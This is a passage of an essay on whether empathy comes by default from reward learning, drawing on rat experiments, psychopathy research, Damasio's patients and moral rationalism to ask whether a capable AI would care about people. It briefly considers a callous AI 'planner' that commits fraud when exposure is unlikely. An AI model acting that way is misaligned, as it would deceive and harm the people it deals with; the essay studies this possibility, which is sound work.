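Suppose the brain of a child called Mia represents each event with three features: whether it is a hug, whether it happens to her (self), and whether it happens to someone else (other). A hug for Mia is (1, 1, 0), and a hug for her brother Tom is (1, 0, 1). Her reward model gives each feature a weight and predicts the reward by adding the weights of the features present. All the weights start at zero.

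Someone hugs Mia, and it feels good, with a reward of 1. Her model had predicted 0, so it raises the weights of the two features present, hug and self, equally, because nothing in the data shows which one was responsible. This repeats after every hug until the prediction is right, at weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Then Mia sees someone hug Tom. Her model hasn't been trained on other people's hugs, but it predicts a reward of 0.5. She feels half as good about Tom's hug as about her own, even though her basic rewards don't involve Tom.

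More generally, if Mia's event has *n* features and someone else's event shares *k* of them, the other event gets *k*/*n* of the value of hers. If Mia's event were described with four features and Tom's hug shared three of them, his hug would get a value of 0.75. An animal's experience that shared only one of the four would get 0.25. This is why Millidge expects more empathy between similar beings.

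But Tom's hug doesn't give Mia the touch that made her own hugs pleasant. Her model predicted a reward of 0.5 but received 0, so it lowers the weights of "hug" and "other". Her next hug is then better than predicted, so the model raises the weights of "hug" and "self" again. After enough hugs of both kinds, the weights settle.

| Mia's model learns from | Weights (hug, self, other) | Value of Mia's hug | Value of Tom's hug |
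|---|---|---|---|
| Her own hugs only | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Her own hugs and Tom's | (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0 |

The weight for "hug" is still positive, so the model still treats the two hugs as similar. The negative weight for "other" exactly cancels that positive weight.

The correction is this clean partly because the example contains only hugs. Suppose Mia also falls, with a reward of −1, and sees Tom fall, which doesn't hurt her and so has a reward of 0. No set of weights can now fit all four events, because the weight on self must be 1 higher than the weight on other to fit the hugs, but 1 lower to fit the falls. If the four events are equally common, the model makes the smallest squared error by valuing every hug at 0.5 and every fall at −0.5, whoever they happen to, so Mia would permanently feel for Tom.

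However, she would also be wrong about her own hugs and falls. A slightly richer model with features for combinations, such as "a fall that happens to me", would get all four events right and stop responding to Tom. So in this example, empathy lasts because the model is too simple to combine what happened with whom it happened to. Millidge suggests that larger models may have wider empathy but may also draw finer distinctions, which in this example remove the empathy.

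### Whether the spillover lasts

Byrnes made this objection in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. The two taste different, so we learn to value them separately. Byrnes thinks that eating tofu yourself and watching a friend eat it are just as easy to tell apart, since only when you are the one eating should you chew and expect to end up full. A world model has to separate the two to make useful predictions, and once it does, the reward model can value them separately too.

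He allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doubts the effect would last five minutes. He thinks an overlap in meaning does last, like the positive weight for "hug" in the table, and that evolved social instincts may use it.

This also answers the argument from efficiency. A brain can avoid the waste of keeping two complete copies of every concept by keeping, for example, one concept of a hug and recording who is getting it. Recording this takes few resources and gives the reward model all the information it needs.

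A commenter suggested a different route to empathy, close to Yudkowsky's, in which running other people's thoughts on our own brains stirs up some of the same feelings. Byrnes replied that we don't carry feelings across an analogy unless the reason for them carries across too. If you like the feel of a fork sliding into tofu, you can expect to like it with feta, but if you only like tofu's taste, the similar feel gives you no reason to want feta. Likewise, a sociopath who saw Ahmed get punched might remember being punched himself, notice that this punch didn't hurt, and carry on cheerfully. Another commenter described winning a strategy game at the last minute and simulating his opponent's dismay well enough, but chuckling because it made him happy.

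Byrnes gives a reason why wincing, at least, might survive. Suppose a flicker at the edge of your vision precedes a punch in the stomach 2% of the time. Tensing your stomach takes almost no effort and a punch can injure you badly, so you should tense every time, even though you will be wrong about 50 times for each time you are right. A brain built for this would learn very little from false alarms, including a wince at someone else's injury. By contrast, a selfish learner that gives up food to spare someone pain is worse off every time, so training should remove that behaviour, as a reader of Millidge's essay argued. The by-product account is therefore more plausible for affective empathy than for empathic concern, which is the kind that would protect people from a powerful AI.

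Another commenter suggested that in a close community the correction might never happen. Other people's happiness often predicts your own, because a contented parent is more likely to feed you and a friend you have pleased may return the favour. If Tom shares his good moods, and his hugs bring Mia an average reward of 0.3, her model will settle on 0.3 instead of 0. Byrnes gives the same answer he gave about wearing boots in the snow, which is that someone who is kind only because it brings a reward will stop once it no longer does.

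Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, thought that people turn useful rules for treating others into moral principles, which they keep even when the rules stop being useful. Byrnes pointed out that it is nearly always useful to put a bookmark in a book, but nobody thinks it is immoral not to. He concluded that we must have an innate drive to take other people's norms seriously. Barnett accepted that people moralise only some useful rules, and suggested that they pick the ones that help others trust them. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how a brain without social instincts would pick them.

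Even a lasting spillover might give an AI the wrong desire. One reader of Millidge's essay noted that if an AI models your liking for chocolate and picks up some of it, the AI will probably want to eat chocolate itself, not want *you* to have it, and the two of you will then compete for the same chocolate. Another reader said that he likes hamburgers and doesn't look at how the meat industry makes them, because he probably wouldn't want one if he did. An agent that feels for others only when it thinks about them can likewise avoid thinking about them.

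Byrnes had already raised his main objection in the comments on Millidge's essay. Millidge replied that empathy often does fade, because people become hardened to sights that used to upset them, and that where it lasts, other circuits keep it going. When the reward model responds to someone else's good fortune, another part of the brain could check whether that person is a friend or an enemy, and then deliver real reward or real punishment. Tom's hug might then be worth 0.4 to Mia and a rival's hug −0.4, and her model would have no error to correct. Millidge describes the spillover as a "low level substrate" on which the brain can build more complex social emotions, including pleasure at an enemy's misfortune.

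He also cites a study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents that used magnetic recordings of brain activity. Both groups first showed a burst of empathy for people on either side, then suppressed it for the other side and strengthened it for their own. Millidge takes this to mean that the first response is automatic and the control is learned. If so, the automatic response survives much longer than five minutes, but the recordings don't show why.

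Millidge concedes a good deal in his answer to Byrnes. He now says adult empathy depends on a circuit that makes a friend's happiness rewarding, which is more or less what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. How the circuit would tell a friend from an enemy remains an open question. Millidge also agreed with several commenters that strong optimisation would eliminate the effect, and said that whether an AI turned out kind or hostile would depend on its rewards and training data. He still thinks developers could use the spillover as a starting point, by finding whatever slight concern for people an AI has and training it to grow. That may work, but the empathy would then be a result of deliberate training. An AI would keep it by accident only if its training never taught it to separate other people's rewards from its own.

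### What rats do when other rats suffer

Millidge supports his prediction about mammals with reports that rats won't pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. The classic experiment is in Church's *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others* (1959). Discover's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail* presents it as self-sacrifice, in which the rat sees what the lever does and gives up its food. Scientific American's *Evidence Implies That Animals Feel Empathy* describes a rat that stops pressing the lever when its neighbour gets a shock.

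In his own summary, however, Church reported that if the rats slowed down at all when another rat was in pain, they soon got used to it and went back to pressing. He then gave some of them six brief shocks, each after a neighbouring rat had been in pain for 30 seconds. Afterwards, those rats slowed dramatically whenever a neighbour was in pain, and although the effect gradually faded, it was still measurable ten days later. Rats shocked at unrelated times slowed less, and rats that received no shocks did not slow in this way.

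This is close to what Byrnes would predict. The rats' initial reaction went away when a neighbour's pain wasn't followed by their own, and the strongest lasting reaction was in rats that had learned that a neighbour's pain meant they would be hurt next. Watanabe and Ono (1986) similarly found that every pigeon pecked less when its neighbour was in pain, as Millidge would expect of a bird, but that the effect weakened with repetition.

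A newer experiment is better evidence of concern. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues gave rats two levers that delivered equal amounts of food. When the lever a rat preferred also began to shock its neighbour, the rat used that lever less, whether or not it knew the neighbour. Rats still avoided the harmful lever when it delivered twice as much food as the other, but not when it delivered three times as much. Rats that had experienced pain themselves avoided harming their neighbour more. This fits Millidge's mechanism, since a value has to be learned before it can generalise to others. It also fits Church's explanation, because a rat that knows what a shock is like has more reason to fear one.

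Hess and colleagues later made it harder for rats to spare a neighbour, according to the review *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025). The rats had to choose between food that came with a shock for the neighbour and no food at all, and females delivered more shocks than males. Rats also distinguish a neighbour's pain from their own. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, sounds signalled whether pressing a lever would lead to a shock for the rat itself, for its neighbour or for neither. The rats pressed less often when the neighbour would be shocked than when neither would, and least often when they would be shocked themselves.

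The best-known experiments test whether a rat will free another. Peggy Mason's laboratory at the University of Chicago first reported in 2011 that rats learn to open a plastic tube with a cagemate trapped inside. Of 30 free rats, 23 learned to do it, compared with 5 of 40 control rats, whose tube was empty or held a toy. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, the rats opened both about equally quickly and often left some chocolate for the other rat.

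The same laboratory then tested which rats a rat will help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a free albino rat in an arena with a trapped rat for an hour a day over 12 days. The trapped rat was either an albino or a black-hooded rat of another strain, and only the free rat could open the door. Some of the free albinos had lived with hooded rats since birth and had met almost no other albinos.

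| Free albino rat | Trapped rat | Free rats that learned to open |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with albinos | Albino cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lives with albinos | Albino stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lives with a hooded rat | That hooded cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Has never met a hooded rat | Hooded stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Once lived with a hooded rat for two weeks | Hooded stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up with hooded rats | Hooded stranger | 5 of 8 |
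| Grew up with hooded rats | Albino stranger | 1 of 8 |

The last row counts against the idea that we feel for others because they resemble us. These rats were albinos, but they left other albinos in the tube. The only one that helped was the only one that had been with other albinos after its eyes opened. Millidge could reply that similarity in the rat's internal codes is what counts, and that a rat raised among hooded rats may well class itself with them. That would save his prediction, but nobody could then test it without measuring the codes. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others.

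The rats may not have been helping at all. Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*, suspected that they wanted company. In one test in the 2011 experiment, the free rats kept opening the door even though the trapped rat escaped into a separate space. But, as *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (2016) explains, those rats had already learned to open the door when doing so brought them company. Silberberg and colleagues used rats with no such experience, and these took much longer to open the door if the other rat ended up somewhere else. The free rats even kept trying a door that never opened. Mice may have another motive, since *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* attributes their rescues to curiosity about the tube.

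*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* defends the empathy account with a drug experiment. Rats on an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing their cagemates but still opened a tube for chocolate, so the drug had not made them too sleepy or clumsy to work the door. If they had freed cagemates only for company, they should have kept doing so on the drug. The paper also cites an experiment in which rats let a soaked companion out of a pool of water but did not open the door when the pool was dry. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues later ran six experiments on soaked rats and concluded that the free rats wanted company and liked being near the water.

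The drug result is good evidence that the free rat's own distress plays a part. But if the rat opens the door to calm itself, that would be affective empathy without concern. The rat would be like the neighbour who feels a widow's grief and cuts her visit short, except that the rat can end its distress only by helping. The dispute continues. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) uses the trapped rat as its test case and examines whether a selfish desire for company could explain the rescue.

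Even if rats feel for each other, this would not show that their empathy comes from spillover. Rats have learned reward models, but they also have social instincts that evolved over millions of years, and both spillover and instinct predict that they will sometimes help. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a learner with no social instincts, which only an artificial system could be.

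### Psychopathy as a fault in reward learning

If empathy comes with the basic design of the brain, Millidge has to explain why psychopaths lack it. He rejects the popular picture of a psychopath as a normal, often very capable person who lacks only empathy. Psychopaths also tend to control their emotions poorly, feel less in general and take reckless risks. He adds that they often have an underactive or abnormal amygdala and poor connections to the VTA, which make it harder to learn from rewards and especially from punishments. He thinks the spillover happens in these regions. So in his view psychopaths have faulty reward models, and their lack of empathy is one result among several.

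This challenges the first step of the argument from psychopathy, which requires people who lack affective empathy but plan as well as anyone else. Psychopaths who are bad at learning from punishment probably plan less well too. But the argument doesn't depend on what caused the lack of empathy, so one highly intelligent person with a faulty reward model and no feeling for others would still be enough.

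Millidge's explanation also needs to be more specific, because poor reward learning could just as well increase empathy. If Mia were slow to learn from her mistakes, she would go on valuing Tom's hugs at 0.5 for longer. A different fault would have to leave her with less empathy than other children. Perhaps her own hugs never acquire much value, say 0.2, so only 0.1 spills over to Tom's. Or perhaps she learns to value only "a hug that happens to me", so her hugs are worth 1 and his are worth nothing.

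If a psychopath's values are dulled, he should be nearly as indifferent to his own future pain as to other people's. If his values only fail to extend to other people, he should fear his own pain and learn from it normally. He would then be hard to distinguish from someone who lacks empathy but is otherwise normal, a kind of person Millidge says is a myth.

Researchers could test this by measuring, in the same people, how strongly each person reacts before a shock to himself and before a shock to someone else, and how quickly he learns to avoid choices that cost him money. If Millidge's reading is right, the people who react least to others' pain will also be the worst at learning from their own losses. The link should hold for the affective items of the PCL-R in particular, even among equally impulsive people, since impulsiveness alone might impair learning. In children, the learning problems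 should appear before the callousness. A sizeable group of callous people who learn from punishment as well as anyone else would be strong evidence against his reading.

Animal experiments could test cause and effect more directly. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning causes enduring punishment insensitivity* describes rats that pressed two levers for food. Rats normally learned to avoid one lever when every tenth press on it brought a shock, but disturbing the VTA during this learning left them insensitive to punishment long afterwards. Researchers could give such rats the two-lever test that Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues used. If Millidge is right, they should be more willing than other rats to shock a neighbour for food. If they spare the neighbour as often as ordinary rats do, a fault in learning from punishment is not enough to remove concern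 for others.

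## The case that an agent without moral emotion reasons badly

Millidge thinks psychopaths learn poorly from reward and punishment, and that their coldness is one result. An older argument holds that nobody can reason well about what to do without feelings, so a psychopath's coldness is itself a defect in his reasoning. If that is right, the argument from psychopathy fails at its first step. Neurologists have defended this view with evidence from brain-injured patients, and philosophers have defended a version of it by asking what rationality requires.

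### Elliot

The best-known patient is Elliot, described in Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was in his thirties, with a family and a good job in business, when a tumour the size of a small orange pressed on his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had damaged in both lobes, more on the right than on the left. The worst damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the lobes.

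The patient's IQ was still in the superior range. His memory, language, attention and arithmetic were fine, and he did well on a card-sorting test that most people with frontal damage fail. But at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date, by size or by relevance. He lost one job after another, put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt, and divorced twice.

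Damasio and his colleagues looked for a hidden flaw in Elliot's intellect. They asked him how a man who has broken his wife's flower pot might keep her from getting angry, and what might happen if a bank teller handed someone too much money. He did at least as well as the comparison group. In an interview about moral dilemmas, he reasoned at a slightly higher level than most American men of his background. After coming up with plenty of workable options in one session, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

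Elliot had lost his capacity for feeling. He told the story of his ruin so calmly that Damasio thought he himself was suffering more than Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and gory accidents, Elliot said that subjects that used to stir him no longer did. Damasio then studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all of them had both flat emotions and poor judgement.

He explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When we imagine the outcome of a choice, the body partly replays how it felt when something similar happened before. This gut feeling, or "somatic marker", steers us away from some options and towards others, so we have fewer left to think through. Without it, a person has to compare everything with everything else. One of Damasio's patients spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next visit, then said "That's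 fine" when the staff picked one for him. (Nerantzi tells this story about Elliot, but Damasio doesn't name the patient.)

The day before, the same man had driven to the laboratory on icy roads. He watched the driver ahead of him panic, brake and skid into a ditch, and then drove calmly over the same patch of ice. Damasio says that having no gut feelings was a great advantage there. So even on his account, a lack of emotion makes some decisions worse and others better.

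### The card game

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara devised what is now called the Iowa gambling task as a laboratory test that such patients would fail. The player borrows $2,000 in play money and tries to make a profit by turning cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this. According to Damasio and *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, the payoffs are as follows.

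| Deck | Gain on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tend to prefer decks A and B at first, but most switch to C and D within about thirty cards. The patients kept choosing A and B, and halfway through the game they were broke and borrowing more. Elliot, who described himself as a cautious person, did the same. By the end he knew which decks were bad, yet he played no better some months later with new cards and labels.

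To test whether the patients simply didn't mind losing, Bechara reversed the game so that every card cost money and some also paid a reward. The patients played this version more or less normally. Damasio's group also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly with emotion. The patients reacted to actual wins and losses much as other people did, but only the healthy players came to dread the bad decks, reacting *before* they took a card from one.

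Critics have attacked almost every part of this. Damasio's group had reported that healthy players start choosing from the good decks before they know which ones are good, which suggests that gut feelings guide them. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned players more closely and found that they usually knew enough to explain their good choices. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this repeat of their experiment had included no patients or skin measurements. Elliot could tell the decks apart and still chose badly, which also suggests that knowing isn't always enough. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists several complaints, including that nobody has established whether the emotion comes before or after the choice.

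The task is also an imprecise way to diagnose individuals. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, reproduced the original pattern in a group of 50 healthy people, but they note that the standard criteria class many healthy people as impaired. One possible reason, shown in the table, is that deck B punishes the player only once in ten cards, so someone who judges a deck by how often it punishes them will like B as much as D.

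A low score doesn't point to a single part of the brain either. In *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report that damage higher up on the outer side of the frontal lobes can also lower it, probably by weakening attention and planning in general. But they cite a study of 344 patients that linked poor play most strongly to the ventromedial region, and on balance they think this region has a special role in the task.

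The poor reasoning may not come from a lack of feeling. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients with brain damage whose preferences among foods, colours and famous people are unstable. Some prefer X to Y and Y to Z but then fail to choose X over Z. Others keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it. These look like failures to keep track of what things are worth. The evidence that the patients' emotions are impaired is much less consistent. One study found that they responded normally when researchers tried to put them in various moods, and another found normal regret in patients whose damage hadn't reached the neighbouring region towards the side of the brain.

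If some of these patients decide badly despite having normal feelings, then good decisions need a working sense of value, and feeling may just be how healthy humans get one. The planner had no feelings and chose between a fair deal and a fraud using only a score for each option.

Even if Damasio is right about feeling, the card game doesn't test concern for others, because only the player can lose. A good player needs to dread his own losses. A swindler who felt nothing for his victims but was terrified of prison would have all the gut feelings the game requires. Elliot's numbness extended to himself, so his case shows at most that people plan badly when they don't care about their own future.

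Patients injured early in life are more useful than Elliot for testing the developmental claim. Damasio discusses an earlier patient who lost most of his frontal lobes around the time of birth. He was not a stupid child, but he never learned to behave normally with other people and never held a job for long. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults who had suffered frontal damage as infants. One had a tumour removed at three months, reached the usual milestones on time, and had only mild trouble in early grade school, but by nine he lacked motivation and had little social life. Both adults had normal basic intelligence but, unlike Elliot, reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. Early frontal damage may therefore stop a child from learning morality while leaving most of the intellect intact. This evidence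 is only suggestive, because the study had just two patients and their damage affected much more than empathy.

### Is it irrational to be amoral?

Damasio thinks psychopaths are another example of reason and feeling declining together, because they repeat their crimes "to everybody's obvious disadvantage including their own". He means the psychopaths we know from the daily news, who are mostly people who got caught. He also warns that his own patients differ from psychopaths in several ways and are rarely violent.

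Philosophers have also debated whether a psychopath's indifference to morality is irrational. Moral rationalists think moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a fully rational agent would be moved by them. Sentimentalists think moral judgement rests on emotion, and that someone without the right emotions could be fully rational and still not care about morality.

Zarpentine, in *Michael Smith, Rationalism, and the Moral Psychology of Psychopathy*, separates three claims that a rationalist might make. The conceptual claim is that calling an act morally required means that reason requires it. The substantive claim is that reason does require such acts of us. The practicality requirement is that anyone who judges an act to be right will have some motive to do it, unless he is being irrational. A "rational amoralist", who reasons well but isn't moved by morality, would directly threaten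 the substantive claim. Zarpentine thinks that if we give up the substantive claim, we should probably give up the conceptual one too, because otherwise we would have to conclude that there are no moral truths.

In *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths are real examples of rational amoralists, people who are rational but indifferent to morality. If a defect in reason caused this indifference, we should be able to find that defect in psychopaths. But they seem to reason about as well as other people, and differ instead in their emotional response to suffering. Nichols concluded that this emotional difference explains their indifference.

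Two philosophers replied that Nichols had underestimated how badly psychopaths reason. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reason, which we use to decide what to do, is impaired. They drop their own projects, ignore obvious risks and fail to take the steps their goals require. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, likewise finds the evidence compatible with rationalism. Someone who can't stick to his own ends, or take his own future seriously, reasons badly. Maibom concludes that rationalists can explain psychopaths' immorality as well as sentimentalists can.

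This is a fair description of many people with the diagnosis, but the way the PCL-R is scored almost guarantees that it will be. Someone who scored zero on all five of its lifestyle items, such as impulsivity and irresponsibility, could reach the threshold of 30 only by scoring the maximum on all of the other 15. So nearly everyone who qualifies has some of the faults that Maibom and Kennett point to, and we can't conclude that callousness causes them.

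The planner can be callous without being short-sighted, or short-sighted without being callous. Suppose a fraud has a 50% chance of exposure, and the planner would lose 20 if exposed. A planner that cares about nobody but takes its future seriously values the fraud at 8 − 10 = −2 and chooses the fair deal, worth 5. If it gives future losses only a fifth of their proper weight, it values the fraud at 8 − 2 = 6 and goes ahead, against its own interests. An equally short-sighted planner with some concern for others (*w* = 0.5) values the fraud at 8 − 5 − 2 = 1 and the fair deal at 6.5, so it stays honest. A callous planner with good foresight waits for a fraud it can get away with, so the callous planners that end up in prison, where psychologists can study them, are the short-sighted ones.

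A rationalist can object that this example assigns separate numbers to prudence and concern for others when they are really one ability. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that my pain next year gives me a reason to act now, even though I don't feel it yet, and that someone else's pain gives me a reason in much the same way. If people respond to both kinds of reason with the same ability, we should expect anyone who can't respond to other people's interests to be careless about his own future too.

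This version usefully predicts that callous but prudent people will be rare or nonexistent. The reverse case is common. Many gamblers and drinkers love their families and still wreck their own futures. They suggest that prudence can fail while concern for others survives, although a rationalist could say that their concern fails too, since it doesn't stop them from hurting the people they love.

Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists should stop looking for a purely intellectual defect in psychopaths. He accepts the evidence that their problem is emotional but, drawing on Damasio, argues that emotions are part of how we respond to reasons. On this view, having the wrong emotions itself makes someone less rational. This is a better defence than Maibom's because it doesn't depend on psychopaths being impulsive. But Damasio's evidence concerns people who lost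 most of their feelings and then managed their own affairs badly. Coates also needs the claim that moral norms are norms of reason, and the case of Damasio's patient Elliot doesn't support it. Elliot could still reason about moral dilemmas at an advanced level, and his worst decisions mainly harmed himself.

### The contrast with autism

Kennett's earlier paper, *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), draws a different lesson from autism. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others think and feel, yet they care a great deal about doing the right thing. Some work out explicit rules for treating people well and follow them conscientiously. Psychopaths are often good at reading people but don't care about doing the right thing. If morality depended on reading other minds, we would expect psychopaths to be the more moral group. Kennett concludes that the core of morality is a concern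 to act on reasons, as Kant thought, and that an agent can have this concern without much empathy.

The first half of this argument is strong. Cognitive empathy isn't enough to make someone moral, and someone with rather little of it can still be moral. A generally intelligent mind needs cognitive empathy to deal with people, but the contrast with autism gives us no reason to expect moral concern to come with it.

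The second half is weaker. Autistic people usually have intact affective empathy, so many of them may behave well because other people's suffering upsets them once they notice it, and their difficulty would be in noticing. We therefore can't tell from the contrast with psychopaths whether affective empathy, empathic concern or respect for reasons explains moral behaviour, since autistic people may have all three and psychopaths may have none. A better test would be to study people who, like the bereavement counsellor, feel little when others suffer but still take great trouble to treat them well. If there are many such people, morality doesn't require affective empathy, though it might still require concern.

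### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Both sides of the dispute assume that psychopaths have trouble with moral judgement, but the evidence for that is mixed. The classic experiment, published by the psychologist James Blair in 1995, relied on a distinction that children learn early in life. Hitting someone breaks a moral rule because it hurts the victim, while talking in class breaks only a convention. One way to test whether someone sees the difference is to ask whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people say hitting would be and talking wouldn't.

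In a 1995 experiment, Blair gave questions like these to psychopathic offenders and to other offenders, and found that the psychopaths drew much less of a distinction between moral and conventional offences. They tended to say that even breaches of convention would be wrong whatever the authorities allowed. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed, which an inmate hoping for release has good reason to want. Nerantzi takes the result to show that psychopaths see every offence as merely conventional, but their answers erred in the opposite direction.

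In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl used a forced-choice design. Offenders had to sort acts into moral and conventional violations, so they couldn't do well by calling every act morally wrong. With this design, an offender's total psychopathy score no longer predicted how well he did, although some groups of psychopathic traits were still related to performance, as was IQ. The result undermines the best-known evidence that psychopaths can't understand morality, though it doesn't prove that all of them do.

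Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) asked psychopaths about moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. Like healthy people and other offenders, the psychopaths thought it less acceptable to cause the harm by physical contact than from a distance. The paper's title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, fairly summarizes its interpretation of the result. The experiment supports the first half of the title better than the second, because someone's judgment of a written dilemma is weak evidence of what they care about.

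A rationalist can say that such answers aren't real moral judgements. Perhaps a psychopath who calls an act "wrong" means only that other people call it wrong, just as an atheist can list which acts are sins. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal with a diagnosis of psychopathy, who wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A person like that could learn to give all the correct answers. But if correct answers can't show that a psychopath understands morality, incorrect answers are poor evidence that he doesn't, and both rationalists and sentimentalists have relied on that evidence.

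In *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, Jalava and Griffiths (2017) argue that philosophers have cited the research selectively, picking findings that suit a theory and ignoring small samples, conflicting results and the variety of people who get the diagnosis. They seem right about Blair's experiment, which philosophers kept citing as settled long after contrary results appeared. Their criticism is also a reason to be wary of anyone who cites only Cima and colleagues for the opposite conclusion.

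### When "rational" includes "moral"

There is also a purely logical argument for rationalism, which doesn't depend on what psychopaths are like. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mention a proposal that AI systems would converge on certain moral principles because of the philosopher Alan Gewirth's "Principle of Generic Consistency". Gewirth's reasoning goes roughly like this:

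1. I act for purposes that I think are worth pursuing.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
4. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has purposes too, so I contradict myself unless I grant them the same right.

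If this argument worked, a callous planner would be making a logical mistake, and a more intelligent planner would be more likely to notice it. Step 3 is the weak point, because a planner can need its freedom, and fight anyone who tries to take it away, without claiming that others *ought* to leave it alone. It can also accept that another agent needs freedom just as much. Both can want freedom without contradiction, just as two chess players can both want to win.

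Myers and Everett also describe the view that anyone who is aware of a moral reason must be moved by it. If moral truths exist and a very intelligent mind could discover them, as it might discover mathematical truths, it could predict which acts people would call wrong, and perhaps which acts really are wrong. It still might not act on that knowledge. Someone could reply that a mind that isn't moved hasn't *really* grasped the truth, but this makes caring part of grasping, and intelligence in the ordinary sense may not be enough for grasping in that sense.

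The same thing can happen to the word "rational". If we define a rational agent as one that responds to every good reason, moral ones included, then a psychopath is irrational by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. This definition may be good for some purposes, and it may be what we mean when we say that a cruel man is blind to something. But we can't infer from it how well he can plan a fraud or run a company.

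In *On Rational Amoralists*, Zavaliy (2012) makes a similar point, arguing that it is either empirically false or conceptually problematic to call amoral people irrational. If "irrational" means bad at getting what you want, we can test the claim, and a single callous person who plans well would refute it. The claim becomes true if being rational includes being moved by morality, but then it is no longer about planning.

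A rationalist who wants to draw conclusions about capable minds has to name a task that doesn't itself involve caring about others and predict that callous agents will do badly at it. Maibom and Kennett do this with prudence and with sticking to one's own ends.

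## What research finds about intelligence and empathy in psychopaths

Maibom and Kennett think psychopaths reason badly, but the argument from psychopathy works only if at least some of them reason well. Psychologists have tested psychopaths for decades, so we can check whether any do.

The first step of the argument requires a person who reasons and plans normally but lacks affective empathy. Most studies examine only one of these two conditions. Even if psychopaths on average have ordinary IQs and very little empathy, it doesn't follow that any one of them meets both conditions, because the more intelligent ones might be those who retain some empathy.

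### Are psychopaths clever?

Cleckley wrote that the psychopath is "usually more clever than the average person". *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* contrasts this with the later view of Hare and Neumann, who saw little reason to believe it. Since Cleckley's time, psychologists have measured both IQ and psychopathic traits in tens of thousands of people, and three meta-analyses have pooled the results.

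*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite ideas. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people are more likely to exploit others because they can get away with it. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people turn to manipulation because they aren't clever enough to succeed honestly. The review found no consistent relation between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative outlook). But it left out psychiatric patients, and also prisoners, for whom the PCL-R was designed.

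Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, put those groups back in and found a small negative correlation. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found almost the same correlation with stricter rules for including studies. For example, a study comparing "psychopaths" with "non-psychopaths" was normally included only if the two groups' PCL-R scores were far apart.

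| Meta-analysis | Who took part | Results pooled | People | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Boyle and colleagues | No prisoners, patients or young children | 48 samples | 10,313 | −0.05 to 0.03 (all three traits) |
| Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | All groups | 105 correlations | 27,094 | −0.07 |
| Michels | All groups | 152 correlations | 34,253 | −0.075 |

The number of people in the second row comes from a preprint of the same analysis by Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018). The three meta-analyses include some of the same studies, so their results are not independent.

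A correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and IQ means that someone's psychopathy score is almost no help in guessing their IQ. Differences in psychopathy account for about half of one per cent of the differences in IQ.

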